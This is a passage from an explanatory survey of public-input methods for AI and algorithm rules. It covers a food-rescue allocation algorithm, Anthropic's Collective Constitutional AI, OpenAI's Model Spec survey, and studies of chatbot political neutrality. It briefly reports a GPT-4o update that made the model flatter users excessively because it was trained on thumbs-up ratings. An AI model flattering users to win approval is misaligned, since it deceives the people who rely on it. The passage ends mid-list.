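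The simulation allowed for opening hours and for the types of food each organisation handled. But a real pantry can also decline a donation or fail to answer the phone, which may partly explain why the dispatchers' allocations were unequal. The researchers compared the algorithm only with dispatchers and with random choice. A rule that one employee wrote using the same eight factors might have done as well. The results therefore suggest that a consistent rule works better than hurried decisions, but they don't show that voting produced a better rule than one person could have written alone.

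### Past choices and considered judgement

People's choices in an hour of quick comparisons may differ from what they would think on reflection. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 112 people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost never changed their answers to easy cases. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual choice about 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Training a model on a single session therefore provides no way to separate people's settled views from passing ones.

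Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of this noise cancels out when many models vote, and that the food charity's voters were well informed and answered carefully. Their reply addresses random errors, but the method of asking can also bias answers in a particular direction. Many participants said that the pairwise comparisons felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind, whereas writing a rule was more abstract. One staff member's learned model stressed travel time, while her written rule favoured poorer areas. She chose the learned model, saying that travel time and the last donation date mattered most in practice.

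A better reply from Lee and colleagues is that their procedure was meant to make people reflect. Participants moved back and forth between cases and principles, and could reject the model the program had learned. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided that size should not matter, and tested this view on new pairs. A man from a recipient organisation chose his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices. His decision supports the objection, since his past choices were not his considered judgement, but it also shows that the procedure let him correct the model.

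Eight of the 23 participants left before they could make this choice, but the final algorithm still used their learned models. Those models had about a fifth of the votes under the charity's weights.

Pairwise comparisons cannot express some views, however long people reflect. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that some people care about how a rule behaves as a whole. For example, someone might want a third of all donations to go to the poorest neighbourhoods. Whether the next donation should go there depends on where the others went, so no choice between two pantries can reveal this wish. The charity's factors partly allow for it by including each organisation's recent donations, but they leave out what its neighbours received. Flanigan and Si also object to making people choose when they are torn between two values. In their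 simulations, letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

*A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) goes further and suggests predicting what people would want if they were better informed and had thought more deeply. This answers the objection in principle. But nobody can check a model of the views they might have come to hold, so the approach loses the best safeguard in the Pittsburgh study, which is that participants can look at models of their own views and say if they are wrong.

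### What the charity uses now

Later researchers have kept the idea of voting models but changed how the votes combine. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests rules that give minorities a proportionate say over a series of decisions, since averaging can let a majority outvote them. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a Borda vote as one way to govern AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but does not put this into practice.

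By 2019, Lee and colleagues had connected their algorithm to the charity's database and planned to deploy it next. The voting version does not appear to have stayed in use. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue now use Suggested Nonprofits, a tool on a software platform that food charities in many places share. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* traces the tool to research with Lee and a colleague but mentions no stakeholder votes. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are close to the donor or have waited a long time. A dispatcher makes the final choice, as nearly all the participants in 2019 had wanted.

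The tool may well have made the distribution fairer. Ridge reports in *People over algorithms* that the quarter of sites that had been receiving the fewest rescues has since received twice as many. Some of that increase could have happened anyway, because sites tend to recover after an unusually poor spell and the volume of donations has been growing.

But distance and time since the last donation are also the two factors that the charity's staff weighted most heavily in 2019. Food Rescue Hero considered adding local data on food insecurity but decided against it for now, because coverage is uneven across the places its partners serve. That is reasonable for a shared platform, but it means the ranking leaves out neighbourhood need, which every participant's model took into account in 2019.

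## Anthropic and OpenAI ask the public how chatbots should behave

A food charity makes one kind of decision, so its stakeholders could work from eight factors and let models of their judgement vote on each donation. General-purpose chatbots answer questions about almost anything, and almost anyone may use them or be affected by their answers. Two AI companies have therefore asked members of the public what general rules a chatbot should follow. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained an experimental model on principles that Americans had proposed and voted on. In 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, surveyed people in 19 countries and used the results to revise its written rules. Both exercises covered fairness among many other subjects.

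### Americans vote on a constitution

Anthropic was already training its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles called the constitution. The model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, an AI judge picks the answer that better fits a principle on the list, and further training makes such answers more likely. Whoever writes the list has a lot of influence over the finished model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of having the public supply the principles.

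A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. Its tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, including "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and one in favour of the AI putting the needs of marginalised communities first. Anyone who had cast 30 votes could add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

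Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote. It places everyone on a two-dimensional map, using a technique called principal components analysis, so that people who voted alike end up close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups. Here it found two, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to 1,094, which is more than the number of participants the paper reports.)

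The researchers chose principles for the constitution using a score called group-aware consensus. For each of the two groups, they estimated the probability that a random member would agree with a statement, then multiplied the two probabilities. Three invented statements show the effect, assuming everyone voted on all of them.

| Statement | Group A agrees (708 people) | Group B agrees (386 people) | All voters agree | Score |
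|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 65% | 88% | 0.65 |
| Y | 90% | 80% | 86.5% | 0.72 |
| Z | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The cutoff was 0.723, so only Z would have entered the constitution, although it has the fewest supporters overall. A simple majority vote would have accepted all three. The score therefore gives the smaller group considerable power to block a principle it dislikes. But it protects only groups that the clustering finds. If 5% of each group objected strongly to Z, perhaps because they shared a religion or a disability, their objections would lower each group's support for Z by only five percentage points.

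The scores were also less precise than their three decimal places imply. Each participant voted on only a fraction of the 275 statements, so a statement received at most about 139 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, a true agreement rate of 85% can easily come out as 80% or 90%. Some statements near the cutoff must therefore have passed or failed by chance.

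The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cutoff. Even so, participants were far from evenly divided on about half of the statements, where the share who agreed and the share who disagreed differed by at least 75 percentage points.

### Less bias and the same capability

The researchers merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's principles, and the other used what they called the Standard constitution, which Anthropic had published and used for Claude. They also compared both with Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model at the time, mainly to check that their training had worked.

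About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and making answers accessible to people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe good behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's more often described bad behaviour to avoid.

To measure social bias, the researchers used a test called BBQ, whose questions cannot be answered from the information given. In an invented example, a passage describes an older and a younger colleague who both took a computing course, and the question is which of them failed. A model that names the older colleague is relying on a stereotype. The model with the public constitution showed less bias than the Standard model on all nine kinds of bias the test covers, with a comparatively large drop for disability. It showed less bias than Claude Instant on six of the nine.

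The model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as the Standard model. It scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the Standard model. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. They slightly preferred the Standard model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons, which was barely statistically significant.

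Another test compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public's model resembled every political group slightly less than the Standard model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. This is a sensible result, since people who hold strong political views may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics. (Whether opponents can agree that a chatbot's political answers are fair is a separate question, with its own tests.)

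The same reluctance may explain part of the improvement on bias. The right answer to the BBQ questions is that nobody can tell, and a constitution that asks for objectivity "regardless of topic" probably encourages a model to say so. The improvement is real but limited, because the test does not measure, for example, whether a chatbot gives worse advice to some groups of users.

The experiment also does not prove that the principles worked better because the public had chosen them. An expert could have written the instruction to be unbiased, and the public constitution also differed in style. The researchers had removed its repetitions, while the Standard one used the word "harmless" six times. A comparison with a constitution that Anthropic's staff had revised in the same style would have separated the effect of the public's values from that of the editing. The experiment does show that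 a company could let the public write these principles without making the model less capable.

### What the researchers decided

Huang and colleagues are unusually open about having chosen the population, the example statements, the scoring rule and the cutoff themselves. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and set the cutoff to take the same number from the public, so that the two would be comparable and training would be likely to work. The number of ideas in the company's own document therefore determined how much agreement a public principle needed. They could instead have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training.

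Some choices that looked technical have since become questions of value. The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. Two years later, models could send emails and use other software, and OpenAI (2025) had a rule against its models reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative, so a panel that met today would have to debate the statement.

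The public also had no say in what should happen when two principles conflict. Each principle entered the constitution separately, and training determined the trade-offs between them. For example, the 1,002 participants asked for a chatbot that is both friendly and objective, but it might have to choose between the friendliest answer and the most objective one. The researchers say such choices will need much more human input. They also had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution.

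The models in the experiment are now several generations old, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has repeated it. The company's current constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), so a new exercise might have to ask people for something other than short rules.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave, on topics ranging from weapons to flattery. Some of its rules rank above others, and users and developers can change the lower ones but not the highest. OpenAI had already tried out public consultation with about 1,000 people when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) in February 2025. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a larger exercise with another group of about 1,000.

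About a third of these participants lived in the United States, and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. All of them could read English, but they were allowed to write in their own language. OpenAI showed each of them between five and 20 prompts from imaginary users, on matters about which people could reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each prompt. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best reply, and had taken the fourth from GPT-4o, one of its models at the time. The participants did not read the Model Spec, and they did not propose their own rules as the Americans on Polis had.

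Participants ranked the four answers and explained their rankings. They also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could write their own. A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published these criteria for 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn him about the law and to avoid repeating the stereotype. But under one criterion the chatbot should object clearly on moral grounds, while under another it should keep a neutral tone, neither scolding nor applauding him.

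About 17 people judged each prompt. If a third of them were American, the other 11 or so had to represent 18 countries. Answers to a single prompt are therefore a poor guide to world opinion, but a pattern that recurs across hundreds of prompts is much more reliable.

### A model that stands in for the written rules

OpenAI wanted to know whether people's rankings agreed with the Model Spec. The staff who knew the intent behind it could not have checked hundreds of thousands of rankings, so the researchers had GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same four answers by applying the Spec's text. They called this setup the Model Spec Ranker.

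On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. This figure probably counts pairs of answers and, if so, is less impressive than it sounds. Four answers make six pairs, so 80% agreement means matching a person on just under five, while a random ordering would match on three on average.

A ranker's measured agreement with people also depends on whether it is compared with individuals or with the crowd. Suppose 10 of 17 people prefer answer A to answer B. A ranker that puts A first agrees perfectly with the crowd's ranking, but with only 59% of the people in it. Hitzig and colleagues found a similar gap in their follow-up, which used a different scoring method based on participants' criteria. The scores matched an individual's preferred answer a little over 60% of the time and the order of answers in the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time.

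Using a model as a stand-in is useful because it tests the text the company published rather than what the staff remember meaning by it. If the model misreads a rule, other readers may misread it too. The model can also apply one version of the Spec to thousands of prompts, then repeat this with a revised version.

However, people may disagree with the ranker because they reject the rule, or because the ranker misunderstood a rule they would accept. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could interpret in many ways. A different model might interpret it differently and produce a different level of agreement.

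Agreement is also ambiguous. GPT-5 Thinking, the ranker, had learned from data about human preferences before it was given the Spec, so it might have ranked many answers as people do even without it. One could test this by giving it a Spec with some rules reversed. If agreement barely fell, the 80% would mostly reflect the model's earlier training.

OpenAI reported especially high agreement on the Spec's sections on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had also used the same model to identify which conversations were about fairness, by grading how relevant each one was to that section. And agreement about chatbot answers does not imply agreement about the choices in the earlier cases. Two people can agree that a chatbot should not help a manager discriminate against women and still disagree about whether a welfare algorithm should equalise the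 false positive rate or the false discovery rate.

The 80% also concerns the written rules, not ChatGPT's behaviour, and the two can differ. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, although the Model Spec discouraged this. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This suggests that people's quick reactions to a chatbot can conflict with their considered views about it.

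### Two ways to draft a change

The ranker disagreed with participants most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new wording.

In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then applied the altered text, and changes were kept if they brought the ranker's results closer to people's rankings. The proposals were largely similar whether the reasoning model received many conversations at once or one at a time.

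In the other method, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each change. This method caught things the automated one missed. For example, in one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read every response when there are many participants.

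Another weakness of the automated method is that the same ranker is used to find problems and to test the fixes. If new wording raises agreement from 80% to 84%, it may express people's values better, or it may only correct a mistake specific to that ranker. OpenAI distinguished between clarifications, which state existing principles more clearly, and changes of principle. Staff had to decide which was which, because they couldn't tell from the agreement score.

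The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal reviews, where reviewers also considered safety policy, other product changes under way and risks that the survey could not reveal. According to OpenAI, a proposal was less likely to succeed if it concerned a higher-ranking rule in the Spec.

### Adopted, refused and deferred

One of the changes OpenAI adopted clarified its rules on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives the old and new wording. The old text already allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows political content for a broad audience, regardless of the topic, politician, party or campaign. The 27 October 2025 version of the Spec contains the new wording, along with an example in which the chatbot writes a persuasive speech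 for a candidate.

This change was modest because a careful reader could have inferred most of it from the old text. The same version includes an example in which the chatbot condemns conversion therapy for gay and trans people, with a note that the chatbot may criticise pseudoscientific practices. Participants and the ranker had also disagreed on this subject, although the Spec does not give the example's source.

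OpenAI refused to allow more political content tailored to individuals or groups, which many participants had wanted. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI both give the reason as the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. An example in the October 2025 Spec shows how a survey participant can miss this risk. A 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the chatbot to change his mind. According to OpenAI, if the chatbot gave a frank reply that drew on these details, anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate, though most people would see no harm in such a reply. The chatbot should instead offer relevant facts and general arguments for the other candidate.

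A participant who ranks four answers to the father has no reason to think about a campaign sending the same request thousands of times. Flanigan and Si criticize pairwise comparisons because they cannot capture views about how a rule works as a whole, and their criticism applies here. OpenAI was right to consider the wider risk, but participants might have accepted the restriction, or suggested a better one, if someone had explained it to them.

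A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults, but the company deferred a decision. It had already said it was exploring the idea, and it wanted more research and product work first.

### The limits OpenAI reports

OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they approved of the changes it had drafted from their answers, and lists this among the study's limitations. It had inferred general rules from opinions about particular conversations, and says it may have misinterpreted what people meant. The credit researchers in Glasgow had helped participants turn their ideas into criteria on the spot, and the food charity's stakeholders could reject a model of their own views. OpenAI's participants had no such check. One would have been practical, because 685 of them came back for the follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues, but they were asked to rank new answers rather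 than new rules.

OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged each behaviour separately. They could say that they wanted a chatbot to write erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence on it. The company had chosen the prompts itself, and the requirement to read English excluded many people. The answers in the survey were also older than its latest work on safe responses. (How far any such sample can represent the world is a general problem for public panels.)

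Another limitation is that people may not trust a process with so many automated steps. This worries OpenAI, which ran the survey partly to give the public more grounds to accept the rules. The worry is reasonable, because a participant who wanted to trace an opinion to a sentence in the Spec would have to follow it through a ranker, a drafting model or researcher, and a private review.

### What became of the public's input

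In October 2025, less than two months after OpenAI released the survey results, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content. He told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Spec published later that month still barred models from producing erotica outside contexts such as art or science. By March 2026 the company was retreating from the plan. *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (Axios, 2026) cited a shift towards business customers and technical trouble, including difficulty in removing references to bestiality and incest.

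The survey probably had little effect on either decision. OpenAI's Spec mentions requests for a "grown-up mode" that date back to 2024, and Axios noted that the announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. The case shows why a panel's agreement with a company's later action is weak evidence that the panel influenced it.

OpenAI has continued this work. In January 2026 Hitzig and colleagues released the participants' criteria so that other researchers could use them. In March OpenAI said it was investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

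On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that OpenAI will keep learning from research, use and feedback, but does not connect any of the values with the 2025 survey. The new version keeps a strong default that models should approach questions objectively. Participants in the 2025 survey agreed with this principle, but the Spec already contained it when they were asked.

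Mowshowitz, a writer who compared the two versions, found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines and the order of authority essentially unchanged. He regretted that OpenAI had treated "love humanity" as a matter of style and removed it. He also complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and were little help with difficult cases. OpenAI chose the survey's prompts because people might disagree about them, so the survey could help with this last problem.

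Public input is harder to trace in a document organised around values. Anyone can compare the old and new sentences about political content, but few people would vote against honesty or care. As Mowshowitz observes, the five values often conflict. The public's opinion would be most useful on how to resolve those conflicts, which neither company's exercise asked about directly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is now asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck, which is a better question than whether they like the values. However, an open invitation mostly attracts people who already follow the subject, whereas participants in the 2025 survey were recruited.

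### Majority principles and the alternative

An objection to both exercises is that the principles most participants favour then apply to everyone. Someone who disagreed with a principle in the American participants' constitution would still have had to use a model trained on it, and so would people in other countries, who had no vote.

Combining judgements can also remove a minority's view. Hitzig and colleagues made a short list of up to four criteria for each prompt, choosing ones that had high ratings and were compatible with one another. They admit that this list often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. For the manager who did not want to hire women, the short list left out both the moral objection and the neutral tone.

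Another prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria included requests to give the Islamic context that explains why people accept the practice, and to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version includes a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but not the Islamic context, so people who read only that version wouldn't know that a participant had thought it important. Probably few, if any, of the people who wrote these criteria had lived in rural Senegal.

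Defenders of public input reply that chatbots will have default rules anyway, and that developers would otherwise write them alone. Huang and colleagues contrast the principles chosen by a representative sample of Americans with those of "a small group of [language model] developers". They also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people may accept principles they dislike if the process for choosing them was fair. In Huang and colleagues' exercise, every participant had an equal chance to propose principles and vote.

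There is a good case for consulting the public rather than leaving the decision to developers alone. People in the minority on Polis had no more influence over Anthropic's original constitution, and the group-aware score protected the smaller opinion group more than an ordinary vote would have. The public's model also showed less bias on every dimension tested, which counts against the fear that a majority would write its prejudices into the rules, though the researchers had removed hateful statements first. But this does not show that any particular way of combining votes is fair, and the case holds only if the public's answers actually decide something. OpenAI kept the final say and rejected a widely shared wish for more tailored political content, which protected people from a risk that participants had not considered.

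OpenAI prefers to address the problem by letting people customise their chatbots, and it has suggested that there might one day be several sets of defaults for people with different values. This works well for matters such as tone, where one user's choice hardly affects anyone else, but badly for fairness, because the person who chooses the rule is often not the person who bears the consequences. The manager in the survey might choose a chatbot that helped him avoid hiring women, and the women who applied to him would have no say in his settings.

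## Political opponents judge whether chatbot answers are fair

Anthropic and OpenAI drafted general rules for chatbots by consulting samples of the public. Some researchers who study political answers instead choose judges who disagree with one another. If supporters and opponents of gun control both think an answer about guns is fair, this is better evidence of neutrality than approval from the developer or from a crowd that mostly leans one way. Two large American studies have used such judges, while AI companies mainly use other models as judges in their own published tests.

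### Slant as users see it

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty, to 24 language models from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared different models' answers head to head and judged whether each one favoured Democrats or Republicans. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations, about 18 per person.

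Comparing two answers is easier than rating one alone. Someone who reads a single answer about the death penalty may struggle to say how slanted it is, but can often say which of two answers is more slanted. Comparisons would only rank the models from left to right, and even the model furthest to the right might lean left, so the researchers also needed to know which party people thought an answer favoured.

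Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output, had the second-largest.

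The Democrats' answers are the most informative part of this result. People with strong views tend to think that even balanced coverage is biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. That effect alone would have led Republicans to see a slant to the left and Democrats a slant to the right, so it does not explain why Democrats saw a slant towards their own party.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried to reduce slant by instructing the model to be neutral. Without this instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had answered that the death penalty should be abolished, and had not mentioned victims' families or deterrence. A Google model that received the instruction gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that US states remain divided. People found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more. Perceived slant fell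 most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so participants may have been rewarding a cautious tone as well as fuller content. A more basic weakness of using perceived slant as a standard is that a chatbot that refuses to discuss the death penalty favours neither party, but does not help anyone who wants to understand the debate.

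### Balanced approval

A few months earlier, Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, had argued in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) that the same percentage of people on each side should approve of a chatbot's default answer to a controversial question, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. An empty answer would fail this standard, which he called maximum equal approval, or balanced approval in plainer words.

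In this first version, the survey would measure "approval" by asking people whether an answer fairly represented their view among others, not whether it was the answer they wanted. Stray took the idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors try to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute can accept as accurate descriptions of their positions, even if the parties disagree with one another.

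Stray also considered a simpler rule, that a chatbot should never change anybody's political opinions. Developers could train a model to follow this rule by rewarding it whenever users' voting intentions stayed the same. But such a model would learn to hide or argue against any good evidence that might change a user's mind. Balanced approval allows an answer to be persuasive, as long as both sides think it treated them fairly.

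Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, gave the idea a formal definition. For a prompt x and a possible answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval. An answer belongs to the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other possible answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

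y* = the answer y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose there are only three possible answers.

| Answer | Side 1 approves | Side 2 approves | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points | Yes |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | Yes |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 | No, both sides prefer B |

B is the neutral answer. C is equally balanced, but both sides approve of it less. A and B have the same average approval if the two sides are equally large. But if side 1 made up 70% of the population, 68% of people overall would approve of A and only 60% of B, so A would rank first in a simple count. Under balanced approval, B ranks first whatever the sizes of the two sides.

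The rule can favour equal approval over higher approval overall. If a fourth answer won 59% approval on side 1 and 85% on side 2, B would still be the neutral answer, although the fourth would please side 2 far more and side 1 only slightly less. Stray and colleagues also consider minimising the ratio between the two scores or maximising the lower score, but both rules would still choose B here. They allow for other forms of balance, such as approval in proportion to each side's size, but then somebody has to choose which form to use.

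### Twenty issues and 7,434 judges

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans are divided, including abortion, deportation and taxes on the wealthy. They took ten questions about each issue from the discussion site Reddit and lightly edited them. Some were neutral, while others were openly hostile to one side. For each question, the researchers collected eight answers of roughly 150 words. Five were the default answers of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The other three came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which wrote an answer for each side and then combined the two into a balanced answer with equally long paragraphs for and against.

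The 7,434 participants each judged four answers on different issues. They first gave their own position, then read a question and an answer without knowing which model had written it. They said how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". This produced 208,152 ratings from only 29,736 readings. About 93 people per side read each kind of answer on each issue, so a gap of several points on a single issue could be chance. The averages over all 20 issues are reliable.

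On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On hate speech and school vouchers, the best answers reached 0.70 with both. The scores are average ratings, not percentages of people. The researchers counted "strongly disagree" as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. If 40% of readers agreed and 60% neither agreed nor disagreed, the score would be 0.60. A score just above 0.60 means mild approval, and the average for each side rarely exceeded 0.70.

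The averages over all the issues were as follows.

| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to the definition of neutrality on 12 of the 20 issues. Each side's approval of it was about six points lower than for an answer written entirely for that side, but about 21 points higher than for one written for its opponents. The gap between the balanced answer and one written for a person's own side was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 points for conservatives on abortion and 14 points for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. The researchers attribute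 these large gaps to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

The default answers of four of the five models leaned liberal, GPT's most strongly. Conservatives approved of the balanced answers, which GPT also wrote, almost as much as liberals did, so the lean must have come mostly from the content of the default answers rather than from a greater dislike of AI among conservatives. On school vouchers and hate speech, however, most of the models' default answers won more approval from the conservative side.

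Grok's default answers show why equal approval is not enough. On average, liberals' and conservatives' approval differed by only about a point, but other answers usually pleased both sides more, and Grok reached the frontier on just one issue. The average also hid opposite leanings on individual issues. Liberals liked its answers on abortion and affirmative action more than conservatives did, while conservatives liked its answers on deportation and transgender athletes more.

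Both studies found the largest liberal lean in OpenAI's models, but their results for xAI's models differ. The studies are more than a year apart and used different models, questions and methods, so the difference may come from changes xAI made to its models or from the tests.

Participants in the study judged answers to strangers' questions, so their reactions may not show how people would respond to balanced chatbot answers to their own questions. Someone who had angrily asked why anyone opposes taxing the rich might have less patience with a paragraph explaining why. Participants also saw each kind of answer only briefly, so their stated willingness to use such an AI again is weak evidence that they would keep using it when a more flattering one was available.

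### Tests that use models as judges

Companies have political as well as commercial reasons to measure bias. In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI. Anthropic published its own bias test that November, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts. A model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, such as one to defend Democratic healthcare policy and one to defend Republican healthcare policy. A second model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main test) then compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

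On 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic ran the Claude models with its standing instructions for political topics but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, because it used only publicly available instructions. These instructions can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to running without them.

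A model can score well on this test without earning balanced approval. If it wrote equally good one-sided essays for a Democrat and a Republican, it would be perfectly even-handed, but each essay might still be unacceptable to the other side. This may be the right standard when someone asks for help with a speech. It is less suitable when someone asks what to think about healthcare, because that person sees only one answer. The two methods still agree to some extent. OpenAI and Meta, whose models had the lowest even-handedness scores, also made the two models with the largest liberal lean in Stray and colleagues' study.

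Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so Stray and colleagues are unfair to it when they complain that companies' tests are proprietary and opaque. Their stronger complaints are that the tests rely on a single American axis from liberal to conservative and do not show whether people on either side find the answers acceptable.

When Anthropic compared AI models as graders of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic presents this as evidence that models grade more consistently than people. They do, but two graders will often agree by chance if both pass most pairs of answers. If each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Consistent graders can also share a bias, particularly if their developers trained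 them on similar text.

Human disagreement may be useful information, because researchers should want to know whether liberals and conservatives differ on which pairs of answers are even-handed. Balanced approval measures such differences. Anthropic does not say what the human graders' politics were, so the 85% figure cannot show whether the graders disagreed along party lines or just made different mistakes.

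The model graders sometimes applied different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response only acknowledged that the issue was complex instead of doing what the user had asked, or in which one side got a more persuasive case. Claude graded such pairs as failures. The choice of grader therefore affected how strict the test was, most noticeably for Llama 4.

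OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes another automated test, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of the question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- inflaming it;
- expressing political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully without being asked to;
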